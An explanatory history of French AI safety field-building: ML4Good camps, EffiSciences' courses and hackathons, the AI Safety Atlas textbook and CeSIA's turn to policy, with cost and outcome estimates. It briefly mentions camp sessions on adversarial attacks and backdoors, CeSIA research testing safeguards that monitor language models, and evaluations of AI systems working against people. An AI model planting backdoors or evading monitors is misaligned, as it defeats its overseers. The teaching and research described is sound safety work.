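# ML4Good, EffiSciences and CeSIA: how AI safety training and policy work grew in France

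## EffiSciences and the first ML4Good camps, 2022–2023

Machine Learning for Good (ML4Good) is a residential camp that prepares people to work in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It began in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a non-profit that tries to turn scientific research towards pressing problems. EffiSciences' AI unit also taught an accredited university course. In 2024 a separate organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), grew out of the unit. CeSIA works on AI safety policy, research and education in Paris.

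Camps and courses like these are a form of field-building, which means bringing people, courses, jobs and institutions into a young field rather than doing its research. The results are other people's careers, which take years to develop and rarely have a single cause. Most of the figures for these three organisations are self-reported.

Much of the early activity took place around two écoles normales supérieures (ENS), small and highly selective state schools that train many of France's academics. The older one, in Paris, is known by its street, rue d'Ulm, and was founded in 1794 to train teachers, according to France Alumni, a network for people who have studied in France. ENS Paris-Saclay is a separate school south of the city. Both are strong in mathematics, which is why the organisers thought France was a good place to start. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors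 pick projects to support, EffiSciences wrote that France had some of the world's best researchers, especially in mathematics and computer science, but no AI safety "pipeline" (the steps that take a student from first hearing about a field to paid work in it) until EffiSciences began building one. EffiSciences was asking for money when it made this claim, but in the same application it was also open about what was still missing.

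### Founders and aims

EffiSciences was founded in January 2022, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Segerie and Berthet, 2023), which describes the AI unit's first year of field-building. By June 2023 the organisation had four employees and about twenty volunteers. Its founders included Jérémy Andréoletti, a doctoral student in computational biology at ENS Ulm, and Siméon Campos, who later founded the AI risk organisation SaferAI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie led the AI unit, Diane Letourneur led the work on biorisks (pandemics and the misuse of biology), and Florent Berthet was director.

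Several of these people came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Andréoletti had helped start the effective altruism group at ENS, and Berthet had co-founded the national association. The student group, Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm, describes its work as projects at the intersection of effective altruism and academic research. EffiSciences set out to do something similar on a larger scale.

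EffiSciences promoted "recherche impliquée" (roughly "involved research") at French universities, the idea that scientists should choose their subjects partly by how much the answers matter to society. Andréoletti and others were writing a report on the idea, with recommendations for French research bodies, and running a seminar on it. At ENS de Lyon, a third school of the same type, EffiSciences had 45 minutes to introduce recherche impliquée to students, who then signed up for a session on a theme such as climate change or biorisks (ENS de Lyon, 2023). AI was the organisation's third subject.

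Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, described the same work in different terms. It gave $9,600 to what it called a university student group encouraging research on topics related to existential risks, and listed AI alignment, biological risks and climate change. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

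### Nine days in a rented house

EffiSciences set out the programme of an early camp in an undated French flyer, *ML for Good*. The organisers expected to hold it near Paris "comme la dernière fois" ("like last time"), so at least one camp had come before it. The camp was free, with help for travel costs, and took about twenty people to a large rented house. Applicants needed strong motivation, a little programming experience and the equivalent of one year of higher education that included mathematics.

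After an evening of settling in and a barbecue, participants spent the first morning on PyTorch, a software library widely used by machine-learning researchers. In the afternoon they built ResNet, an image-recognition network, from scratch. On day two they wrote three standard optimisers (SGD, RMSProp and Adam), which are procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. They then turned to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause the network to make a mistake, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training.

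Participants spent all of day three rebuilding GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. On day four they ran experiments on language models and tried tools for seeing what a network responds to, including GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced its classification. Day five covered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and the afternoon was free. Day six covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Participants generated images that strongly activate a chosen part of a ResNet. They also used the "logit lens", which shows a language model's provisional prediction of the next word partway through its computation.

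AI safety first appeared by name on day seven, with a morning on the literature and an afternoon comparing "prosaic" research agendas, which work with systems like those already in use, to more theoretical ones. Participants chose a project on day eight and worked on it until the end of day nine.

The written curriculum was a deep-learning course with one day of safety reading, but the evenings added more safety material. Dana and colleagues describe about seven hours of technical sessions a day at the start of a camp, followed by talks on the safety literature, presentations by researchers and a summary of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used reading course. Richard Ngo, who compiled that course, designed it as eight weeks of readings plus a project, without practical programming. The French camp taught both programming and safety, with two teachers for 16 to 20 trainees.

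### What came from Berkeley

The technical half came from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, a Californian AI safety laboratory, ran in January and August 2022. Segerie was a teaching assistant at MLAB. EffiSciences said on its page for the summer 2023 camp that it had compressed MLAB's three-week technical programme into ten days.

The French camp clearly borrowed from the schedule in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck Shlegeris and Max Nadeau, 2022). Both programmes include building ResNet and GPT-2 from scratch, writing optimisers by hand, interpretability exercises on the two networks, policy gradients and a final project. The French flyer omits MLAB's more demanding engineering: writing a small clone of PyTorch, building a second language model (BERT), and splitting the training of a large model across several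 machines. MLAB participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five days a week, or about 120 hours over three weeks. The French camp had about 40 hours of technical work, spread over six seven-hour days less a free afternoon.

Redwood also wanted people who were already strong programmers, whereas EffiSciences told applicants unsure of their coding to apply anyway. With a third of the hours and less experienced participants, a camp could not train engineers to the same level, and Dana and colleagues did not expect it to. They thought that a camp had most of its effect by getting people started in AI safety, that the technical teaching was secondary, and that participants should leave believing they could do meaningful work within two years. A short camp was also much cheaper. ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0* credits MLAB and ARENA, a similar programme in London, for the engineering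 material, and adds many more workshops on strategy, governance and conceptual questions. MLAB's participants had been surprised by how little the main curriculum covered alignment.

However, the shorter design assumed that participants would learn elsewhere what the ten days left out. Dana and colleagues preferred to keep people learning after the camp through study groups and hackathons.

### The other formats

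EffiSciences tried several other ways of reaching students in the same period, and Dana and colleagues reported the results in June 2023. Besides the formats in the table, the unit taught its accredited course, the Turing Seminar.

| Format | Scale | What the organisers counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good camps | 2 camps, 36 participants | 16 people "highly involved" |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 events, about 150 students | 3 people "highly involved" |
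| Hackathons hosted for Apart Research | 4 events, mostly for people already in the field | 3 prizes, no finished publication |
| Introductory talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
| One-day trainings | 3 days, 45 students | No figure for later involvement |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 groups of 5 | "did not work well for upskilling" |

EffiSciences' second hackathon, which opened in January 2023 on a competition site run from ENS, asked students to sort photographs of faces into old and young. As EffiSciences' *New hackathon* explains, each picture also had the word "old" or "young" printed on it, and in the labelled training pictures the word always matched the face. A program could therefore score perfectly in training by reading the word and ignoring the face, then fail on pictures where the two didn't match. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity*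 (2023) compares this with a known medical failure, in which software meant to detect collapsed lungs learned to spot the drain that doctors had already inserted in the patient's chest. The exercise was sound, but the organisers came to think that the hackathons had taken too much time and money (about €12,000) and that students would have gained more from debating AI risks than from struggling with PyTorch. They still credited the events with making EffiSciences known in French institutions.

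Talks failed because listeners don't get quick feedback, and Dana and colleagues concluded that engaging someone seems to require individual contact. They were more hopeful about the training days, which cost €100 in food and helped them find candidates for the camps.

The gap between the camp's 44 per cent and the hackathons' 2 per cent reflects who attended as well as the effect of the events, which complicates any ranking of the formats. Camp participants had applied to spend ten days of their holidays on the subject, and some had already taken part in another format, while part of the hackathon audience was completing a course assignment.

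EffiSciences launched the Lovelace groups in November 2022 as the follow-up to the short camp, so they matter most for judging it. Most members had already attended a camp. Each group was meant to meet weekly and hold its members accountable for their work, so that they would need little mentoring. The groups that met online struggled to agree on times and soon stopped meeting. Once they were on their own, some members ran out of time or motivation and gave up. They could have asked the organisers for help but did not.

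Dana and colleagues recommended that anyone repeating the experiment set a weekly curriculum, encourage weekly meetings and provide a mentor at least every three weeks. By contrast, attendance at the unit's own Friday sessions at ENS Ulm grew from a couple of people to about fifteen within two months. Each session had a talk and a discussion, after which people worked side by side. An undated EffiSciences call for project mentors describes another remedy, in which each supervisor would meet one to three students for an hour or two a week over about three months.

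### What a camp cost and what it yielded

Dana and colleagues compared formats using their own estimates of how much extra work on AI safety each activity would lead people to do in the coming months. They measured this in "counterfactual full-time equivalents", so two people working half-time because of a camp would count as one. The two French camps scored 7.4 in total, or 3.7 per camp.

Dana and colleagues put the cost of a camp at about €900 per participant, or roughly €32,400 for 36 participants. That is about €2,000 for each of the 16 highly involved people, or about €4,400 for each of the 7.4 full-time equivalents. The hackathons cost €12,000, or €4,000 for each of the three involved people. The camps therefore cost about half as much per involved person, a smaller advantage than the twentyfold difference in the percentages.

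The €900 per participant looks plausible as a cash cost. Open Philanthropy gave $21,092 to Lausanne AI Alignment, a Swiss student group, for a camp of the same length, or $1,050 to $1,320 per participant if that camp was the size of the French ones. It is unclear whether the French figure includes the teachers' pay and the weeks of preparation, and Dana and colleagues mention the "great amount of work" that camps require. If staff time doubled the cost, a full-time equivalent would cost nearly €8,800, still much less than a year's salary.

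The figure of 7.4 is much less certain. Dana and colleagues described it as 3.7 new full-time people who "started working on AI safety" after each camp, but they defined it as a forecast for the months ahead. They also used "working" broadly, and the activities they counted across all formats included studying, writing blog posts and helping to run courses, as well as internships and policy jobs. The weakest part of the estimate is the counterfactual share, which the organisers estimated themselves without a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Dana and colleagues advised other field-builders that most of their impact would come from a very few people, whom they could recognise in advance by their exceptional intelligence or motivation. Those people are also the most likely to have found AI safety without a camp.

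A smaller problem is that Dana and colleagues give two totals without reconciling them. They open with 30 students who were turning their careers towards AI safety, then later count 43 highly engaged people whose time adds up to 23 full-time equivalents. The larger number probably includes the unit's founders and volunteers, who have their own row in the table of estimates and were not students EffiSciences had reached. On the larger count, the camps account for about a third of the total effect.

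None of this overturns the organisers' ranking, since the camp led on every measure they had. ML4Good has kept to that judgement. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar in a later interview that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit full-time. The 2023 figures don't show how many of the 16 would have reached the same point without the camp.

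### Too few places to go

Committed participants still needed somewhere to work. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants after the first round of its own bootcamp, but EffiSciences had no laboratory that could hire people in the same way. Dana and colleagues wrote that the existing routes into research were "clogged", that many of the students they trained could not find a first internship, and that good students who wanted one in France found almost nothing related to AI safety. Programmes abroad, such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, could not take them all. In its funding application, EffiSciences said that one way the whole project might fail was that people would be trained and then left searching for jobs.

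The organisers responded by creating places themselves. By June 2023 they had one research intern, hoped to offer more internships, and were looking into opening an AI safety laboratory at a Paris university.

Participants in the first ML4Good camp formed Lausanne AI Alignment (LAIA), based at the Swiss technical university EPFL. With help from EffiSciences, LAIA ran its own camp in February 2023. Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organised another in Germany. EffiSciences offered groups running their own camps teachers, notebooks and logistical advice, and considered Italy and India as the next locations. Its own session of 31 July to 9 August 2023, held in a village forty minutes from Paris, was for international candidates.

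By the time of the Manifund application, there had been two camps in Switzerland and one in Germany, organised mostly by former ML4Good participants. Dana and colleagues had left the foreign camps out of their estimate, and including them would have raised it. These camps are firmer evidence of ML4Good's effect than the 7.4 figure, because running a ten-day camp is an observable action, and the Lausanne group grew directly out of the first one. But these alumni were now field-builders themselves, and their participants would need internships too.

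## The AI safety course at the École normale supérieure, from 2022

Students could count the Turing Seminar, EffiSciences' university course, towards their degrees. Segerie created it and became its head teacher in 2022. In his CV, he lists an engineering degree from the École nationale des ponts et chaussées, followed in 2020–21 by "Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage" (MVA), a selective master's programme in AI at ENS Paris-Saclay. He then applied machine learning to brain imaging as a research intern and spent a year as chief technology officer of Omniscience, a start-up that tried to build a search engine for partly automated literature reviews. From 2022 to 2024 he headed EffiSciences' AI unit, where he also designed the ML4Good curriculum. He is now executive director of CeSIA.

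### What the course taught

The first version had ten two-hour sessions and, by Dana and colleagues' count, about 1,001 slides. It began with what the best AI systems of the time could do, then covered threat models (accounts of how such systems might cause serious harm), and ended with interpretability in image-recognition networks and in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Segerie loosely based the syllabus on AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that the camps also used. Dana and colleagues advised teachers of similar courses to make them very interactive, with ten-minute discussions between participants and exercises after each part.

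Dana and colleagues reported three courses in "France's top 3 universities" in the first year, naming MVA, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. MVA is a programme at ENS Paris-Saclay, so this looks like three courses at two schools. EffiSciences also offered researchers an AI safety exam for their own courses, and Segerie helped assess students' safety projects in MVA's existing course on responsible machine learning.

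### How an outside association gets a course accredited

A course is accredited when a school accepts it as part of a degree, and students who pass it earn credits. Universities across Europe use ECTS credits, and a full year of study is worth 60. Credits, which EffiSciences' talks and study groups could not offer, give students a reason to keep attending and hand in work. Within a university, they are also worth more than the LinkedIn certificates that CeSIA now offers to people who complete courses based on its teaching material.

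EffiSciences cannot award credits itself, and its biorisk seminar at ENS Ulm is a well-documented example of how it worked with a school that could. EffiSciences's *Séminaire Biorisques* lists Professor Eric Michel as the "référent scientifique" (scientific sponsor) for the 2024–25 session. Tristan Ruffiot, a doctoral student at the Institut Pasteur, ran the seminar using material that four other people had prepared. It took place over eleven Tuesday evenings, with six lessons, four public events and an assessment session. Students from every department could attend, and there were no prerequisites.

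Students who passed earned 3 ECTS credits, a twentieth of a year's work. They wrote a report of about four pages proposing a project to counter a biological risk, then presented it to the group. The organisers graded the projects on feasibility and on how much difference they would make, criteria similar to those EffiSciences wanted scientists to use when choosing research subjects.

It is unclear whether the AI course had the same arrangement, because Dana and colleagues do not name a professor responsible for it or say how many credits it was worth. They make starting a course sound easy, suggesting that anyone with a capable teacher send "a couple of emails" to ask about running one. Someone inside each school must still have approved it, and Segerie's connection with MVA may have helped.

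### The first-year results

Forty students attended the three courses. By June 2023, five of them wanted to train further in AI safety, and two were going to teach the course the following year. Dana and colleagues concluded that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". The camps did much better. 44 per cent of their participants were "highly involved", which is a higher bar than wanting more training.

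Dana and colleagues partly blamed the course's low conversion rate on a shortage of AI safety internships in France. That shortage affected camp participants too, so it can't explain much of the difference between the formats. The difference is more likely due to who attended, since a course for credit, unlike the camps, also attracts students who are merely curious or need an option that fits their timetable. Reaching those students is one purpose of a university course, even though it lowers the conversion rate. The two future teachers may have mattered more than the five who wanted further training, because a course that depends on one person could end when that person leaves. Jeanne Salle later taught the seminar at ENS Ulm, and Camille Berger co-led it there, though it isn't clear that either was among the first forty students.

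The organisers thought the main benefit was credibility. They expected the course to strengthen their relationship with the universities and lead to further collaboration, and they planned to present themselves to journalists as the only people who had taught such a course in France. There is some support for their view. The schools kept the course, enrolment rose to about 100 a year, and by late 2024 CeSIA was contributing to an online course with ENS Paris-Saclay.

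Dana and colleagues argued that the seminar "proves" that topics such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, are scientifically mature enough to teach. That claim is too strong. Two schools agreed to give credit for the subject, which is useful to a young field but is little evidence of the quality of its results.

### What students produced

In November 2023 the seminar ended with a weekend hackathon for students at both schools. Forty-four participants submitted 28 projects, according to EffiSciences' *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon*. Most of the projects it highlighted summarised or critiqued existing work on subjects such as DeepMind's alignment plan and the debate over releasing powerful models openly.

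David Heurtel-Depeiges applied dictionary learning, a method Anthropic had recently tried on a small language model, to an image-recognition network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret. Dictionary learning re-expresses the neurons' activity as a larger set of "features", in the hope that each will stand for one thing. Heurtel-Depeiges examined 100 random features and judged that 46 had a single, understandable meaning, compared with 2 of 100 random neurons.

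This is a striking difference for a weekend's work, but it depends on a person judging what pictures have in common. One reader thought that a feature described as "pointy objects with a metallic aspect" responded to such objects only when they were packed in rows. The reader suggested checking the description by giving it to a model that can interpret images, asking the model to pick matching pictures from a random sample, and comparing its choices with the pictures that activate the feature.

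Gurvan Richardeau and Raphaël Pesah studied press coverage. In a set of 1,644 publications on AI safety from the previous five years, more than 80 per cent dated from 2023. They also found about 57,000 articles from that year on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, compared with 18,000 on AI safety. About 71 per cent of the AGI articles treated it as a good thing and 23 per cent as a worry. The organisers wondered whether such figures could measure the effect of public outreach.

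The course covered interpretability at length, although Segerie, its teacher, doubted much of the case for it. He had published an essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, questioning the usual reasons for thinking that interpretability will make AI safer. Two students, Gabriel Ben Zenou and Joachim Collin, criticised his argument in a document, and he replied in the margins.

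### Was it the first in the European Union?

Segerie's CV credits him with "the first university-accredited course on general-purpose AI safety in the EU". ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), an announcement for a talk he gave in Paris, repeats the claim without qualification. In a shorter biography, Segerie more cautiously calls it "one of the only" accredited courses of its kind in the EU. When CeSIA introduced itself in late 2024, it described the course as the first and only one in France but was unsure about the rest of Europe, writing "the first one in continental Europe since 2022?" and adding in a footnote "and in the European Union?".

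Without the qualifier "general-purpose", a claim to have taught "AI safety" first would be hard to defend, because universities taught the reliability and security of machine learning well before 2022. The French term is also ambiguous. CentraleSupélec's *Sécurité de l'IA*, a 15-hour course taught in Rennes in 2024–25, has a title that also translates as "AI safety", but its subject is cybersecurity: how to use AI to defend computer systems, and how attackers can fool AI-based ones.

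Other European universities now teach AI safety. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety*, a master's course with lectures and exercises in summer 2026, carries 6 credits. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* had room for 20 students, and the University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a weekly seminar. All three sessions came at least three years after the French course began, so they don't show which university was first.

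While planning a textbook, Segerie and his co-authors looked at AI safety courses around the world. The examples they published came from Cambridge, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT, none of them in the EU. That is consistent with the claim, but they were looking for courses that might use their book, and they listed only some of what they found. Confirming the claim would require searching European course catalogues for 2022 and earlier, and one overlooked seminar could disprove it. The course can safely be called one of the first, but it is plausible and unproven that it was the first.

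### From slides to a textbook

Segerie's reading material, like that of most AI safety courses at the time, consisted largely of links. Each linked post assumed knowledge that beginners lacked and sent them to further posts, which often used different names for the same idea. Markov Grey had taken part in and led several AGI Safety Fundamentals groups, where he saw about half the participants leave by the fourth week. Often only two or three of the original ten or twelve still attended regularly at the end. Grey had begun writing one-page summaries of the readings in 2022. With Segerie and Salle, he set out to turn the seminar into a single text that a student could read from start to finish.

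They asked for money on Manifund after seven or eight months of unpaid work. Ryan Kidd, who was distributing grants through the site, gave the minimum they needed for Grey to start full-time at once. Kidd liked the plan for a free online book that the authors would keep updating, and thought that student groups needed ready-made material. However, he did not know Grey well, and he advised the team to find more editors with experience in strategy and governance. Kidd thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to support the project, but it shared the cost of the first six months with him.

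The result, the *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), has nine chapters. Like the seminar, it opens with capabilities and risks and closes with interpretability. The chapters in between cover strategies, governance, evaluations, how to specify goals, how systems generalise from training, and how people might supervise AI that outperforms them. By early 2025 it was more than 600 pages long.

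Grey and Segerie released two chapters as separate papers in 2025. *Safety by Measurement* reviews methods for testing AI systems. The corresponding chapter of the *Atlas* distinguishes what a system can do, what it tends to do by default, and whether people can keep it safe when it works against them. Two 2026 papers on related problems, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, cite it.

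The other paper, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), is the book's second chapter. Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment, and systemic effects that no single actor chose. They also rank risks by severity, calling a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows for recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. They accept that many real cases fit more than one category.

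Alejandro Acelas planned to use the chapter at a bootcamp. He found a talk based on it clear but thought the talk overstated two results on biological risk. In one case, the talk left out that a chatbot's plans had contained critical errors. He still wanted participants to hear the talk, but not as their only view of the future of AI.

### Who reads it, and whether the course still runs

CeSIA reports more than 1,000 students "directly reached". Its *Impact* also gives a figure of 7,300 independent readers a year, projected from web traffic. In an early list of users that Grey posted on Manifund, ML4Good accounted for 250 students a year and the two ENS for 100, out of 460 to 480. About three quarters of these students therefore came through programmes founded by Segerie, one of the book's authors, and many of them will have read the book because their teachers assigned it.

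Outside use has since grown. Grey listed AI Safety Collab, an international programme of online study groups, with 80 students, and it had more than 300 in the second quarter of 2025. A student group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver used the book and chose it again for its next course, which is better evidence of quality than the number of readers.

The team's 2025 funding request on Manifund, *AI Safety Atlas*, sought between €47,000 and €183,000. The team had one full-time member and warned that the book could go out of date faster than anyone could revise it by hand. Grey had started using AI tools to search and summarize new research. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average, and the older ones 3.7.

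The seminar became shorter. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists it as seven two-hour sessions plus a project, within MVA, and by October 2025 CeSIA had marked it as completed. The 2023 course finished in November, so a course on the same calendar would still have been running then. Either there was no autumn session in 2025 or CeSIA had not updated the list. Segerie still described himself as head teacher in early 2026, but there appears to be no public listing for 2026–27, and it is unclear whether the course still runs.

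## CeSIA is founded and ML4Good becomes a separate organisation, 2024–2026

For its first two years, EffiSciences' AI unit concentrated on training students and treated public advocacy as a low priority. In 2024 its leaders turned the unit into CeSIA, with policy and public debate among its main activities, and began moving the ML4Good camps into a separate organisation.

### A centre inside EffiSciences

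CeSIA has given two dates for its creation. It wrote in a funding appeal on Manifund that EffiSciences had established it in May 2024, but gave March 2024 in its launch announcement late that year. Neither can be the date of legal registration, because CeSIA was still legally part of EffiSciences when the appeal appeared. Nathan Metzger had been unable to donate through the appeal, and complained of its high minimum, short deadline and low visibility. Florent Berthet told him to give through EffiSciences' donation page and offered to set the money aside for CeSIA.

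Most of the founding team came from EffiSciences. Segerie became executive director. Berthet, until then the director of EffiSciences, took charge of operations, and Manuel Bimich, who had worked with the AI unit since its early days, took charge of strategy. Alexandre Variengien, the head of research, had been an intern at Redwood Research and was second author of a well-known interpretability paper. He did not stay long on the staff, and the launch announcement lists him as a co-founder and outside collaborator. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became part-time scientific director. When CeSIA announced its turn to policy, it had money for a head of policy but was still looking for one.

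The appeal set out a twelve-month budget of $338,000: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for research grants, internships and events, and $52,000 for offices, equipment and other general costs. CeSIA had already raised $150,000, which would pay the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's salary.

CeSIA presented the salary line as covering six full-time equivalents, but it probably covers only the posts that still lacked funding. The $150,000 comes to $60,000 for each of two and a half posts. Dividing $212,000 among the other three and a half gives almost the same figure, while dividing it among all six gives only $35,000. If so, the first year would cost nearly $490,000, of which CeSIA had raised a little under a third.

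CeSIA evidently raised at least a large part of the rest, since by the launch announcement it had eight employees and three freelancers, more people than the appeal had planned for. It named its main funders as Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation, but did not say how much each gave. Some of the money was for specific projects and some for general use. The list includes no French public body or foundation, although CeSIA most wanted influence in France.

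### Why the founders turned to policy

CeSIA's founders argued that technical work alone would not make AI safe, because any solution would still depend on policymakers and the public understanding why it was needed. They described AI safety as fundamentally a coordination problem. They also wanted to focus on work that nobody else was likely to do. EffiSciences had applied the same counterfactual reasoning to its training formats.

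They had several reasons for starting in France. The French government had expressed strong reservations during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and CeSIA feared that without its work, France might adopt positions that undermined international coordination. The country hosted Mistral AI and offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also strongly supported open-source AI, which CeSIA thought could make misuse harder to control. In February 2025 France would host the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that gave the new organisation an audience and a deadline.

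This is a reasonable case for adding policy work, but a weaker one for prioritising it over training. If the obstacle is officials' lack of understanding, one remedy is to train people who will become officials or advise them, and ML4Good later designed a course for that purpose. The summit better explains the timing, because a training camp takes years to affect policy and CeSIA had less than a year before it.

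The change also gave research a different role. CeSIA valued technical projects partly because they could create "new narratives" for discussing AI risks, and Berthet described the projects as a way of making contacts in public institutions. The first project tested the safeguards that monitor language models. Officials find demonstrated failures more persuasive than hypothetical ones, but an organisation that chooses research for its persuasive value has a reason to look mainly for failures.

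### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the plan in the comments on the Manifund appeal. He said advocacy, research and field-building seemed very different things for such a small, new organisation to attempt at once. He asked why CeSIA had chosen to do all three and how worried it was about spreading itself too thin.

Berthet agreed that this was a risk and said CeSIA might have to narrow its work, but he thought it was worth trying several approaches first to see which had the most effect. He argued that all three activities mattered for changing France's position and supported one another, and that more than 15 committed volunteers gave the team extra capacity. After two years, the training ran smoothly and brought in volunteers. The research needed only a few people and could shrink to a handful of tests if money ran short.

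His account of advocacy was less reassuring. CeSIA had one employee working about half-time on public awareness, with three or four volunteers, and was still finding out which methods worked. It was discussing technical collaboration with public institutions but had not yet begun policy advocacy. Advocacy, which was supposed to distinguish CeSIA from EffiSciences, was therefore the least developed of its three activities. Volunteers could help with the workload but could not replace experienced policy staff, whom CeSIA described as hard to find.

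CeSIA's launch announcement still listed four areas of work (governance, research, teaching and public outreach) and repeated that the organisation might cut back. It had done so by early 2026, when Segerie described in his CV a team of seven working on three tracks, all concerned with policy. The French track covers domestic AI governance and influence in the G7, the European track covers the implementation of the AI Act, and the international track seeks binding agreements on "red lines" (uses or behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit everywhere).

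The team was about the same size as at the launch but had a narrower purpose, which bears out Nanda's concern and fits Berthet's plan to experiment first and drop things later. The camps were the largest activity to leave CeSIA. It still maintains its textbook, so it has not stopped teaching, and it has continued to publish research.

CeSIA's recent fundraising and hiring follow the same direction. In *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), it sought at least $150,000, and ideally $400,000, for diplomatic work on red lines. The minimum for this one project equalled the total CeSIA had raised by the time of its first appeal. In May 2026 it advertised for a head of policy analysis, a communications lead and an operations associate (CeSIA, 2026). The advertisement, which does not mention training, set an 18-month goal of helping to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with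 binding ones.

CeSIA explained that goal by comparing AI with banking before the 2008 crisis. Banks used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, some supervisors could inspect the banks' accounts but not force changes, and rating agencies were paid by the firms whose products they rated. The comparison is a good argument against letting companies assess themselves, but it does not show which binding rules would work for AI.

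### ML4Good on its own

Before ML4Good had its own organisation, its organisers planned one camp at a time, and funders often paid local hosts. Open Philanthropy gave €53,000 to Effective Altruism Germany for a ten-day camp, according to its grant page *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good bootcamp 2024* (2024). It also reported giving £82,300 to Dandelion Labs for two camps in the UK. Some camps received money from Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education and exchanges. CeSIA reported this support in its launch announcement, so European public money reached the camps before the separation was complete.

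The same announcement described the plan for a dedicated organisation. Nia Gardner, who had co-organised an early German camp, would be executive director, and the organisation planned to run ten camps a year. Gardner and Carolina Oliveira became the only full-time staff, and teachers and assistants worked on contract.

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the expansion. It gave ML4Good £114,504 in January 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025). Good Ventures, its partner foundation, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years, which brings the total to £824,000.

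Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good would run 12 camps in 2025. By August the expected total was nine, according to ML4Good's job advertisement *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025), which also listed 15 camps to date and more than 300 alumni. Nine was still a large increase on the two French camps of the first year. Oliveira had mentioned that it was difficult to run several camps at once and to find applicants outside the circles that already knew about AI safety.

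The advertisement also shows how few people ML4Good relied on. It offered £60,000 a year for a director or co-director to do everything from fundraising and strategy to buying groceries and sometimes fixing the internet. Oliveira had left by the time Gaspar published the interview, so ML4Good was replacing one, and perhaps both, of its two full-time employees during its busiest year.

By May 2025, camps had taken place in France, Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Italy, Brazil and Colombia, according to ML4Good (2025). Singapore and Canada followed later that year, and ML4Good announced camps in South Africa for April 2026. The Brazilian camp, held in July 2024 in partnership with the Condor Initiative, led to the creation or revival of four AI safety groups in Latin America, by CeSIA's account. Something similar had happened in Lausanne after the first French camp.

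### Getting a place, and what it costs

Oliveira told Gaspar that a typical camp receives 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 people and accept about 20.

ML4Good used to select people from a written form alone. It added interviews because applicants could use language models to write convincing answers, including about their motives. An interview lasts about 15 minutes and has three or four questions, mostly on motivation and future plans, which count for more than technical background. The interviews for a whole round take about ten hours in total, which is little time for a better choice of participants.

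Applicants rejected after an interview could also serve as the comparison group that EffiSciences' 2023 estimates lacked. ML4Good turns away about 20 of them per camp and could compare their later careers with those of participants. The comparison would be imperfect because the interviewers presumably choose the stronger half, but it would be much better than relying on participants' own reports. ML4Good already surveys participants after the camp.

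Oliveira put the average cost of a camp at €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. Staff are the largest expense, followed by the venue. One eight-day camp for 20 people cost €22,000, or €1,100 each. The most expensive camp she recalled cost about €40,000 for 26 participants, also about €1,500 each.

These figures are higher than EffiSciences' €900 per participant in 2023, which may not have included teachers' pay. Oliveira thought camps had probably cost more when organisers arranged each one from scratch. The grants to local hosts support her view, at €53,000 for the German camp and about £41,000 for each British one, although a grant can be larger than the camp's final cost.

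The average also appears to exclude the cost of central staff. Nine camps at €30,000 each cost €270,000 a year, and two salaries at the level advertised for the director would add about €140,000. The total of €410,000 is about €2,300 per participant and close to one year's share of the larger Open Philanthropy grant (about £355,000). A single funder could therefore be covering nearly the whole programme, and ML4Good would be hard to sustain at this size if that funder withdrew.

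### Two tracks

The camps now last eight days and have two tracks. When ML4Good announced its spring 2026 camps, it said the technical track was for people with some technical background who want safety jobs that require it, and the governance and strategy track was for people interested in policy, operations, media or field-building. Tuition, food and accommodation are free. Participants do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and pay for their own travel, with help for those who need it.

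ML4Good held its first governance camp in France in July 2025. It lasted ten days and required no technical knowledge. About 40 per cent of the curriculum came from the technical camps. The programme included policy analysis, threat models, public speaking and individual career advice, according to *ml4g is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (carolinaollive, 2025). Segerie was due to teach, and Oliveira hoped to attract people from think tanks and government, as well as "super-connectors" who could introduce others to the subject.

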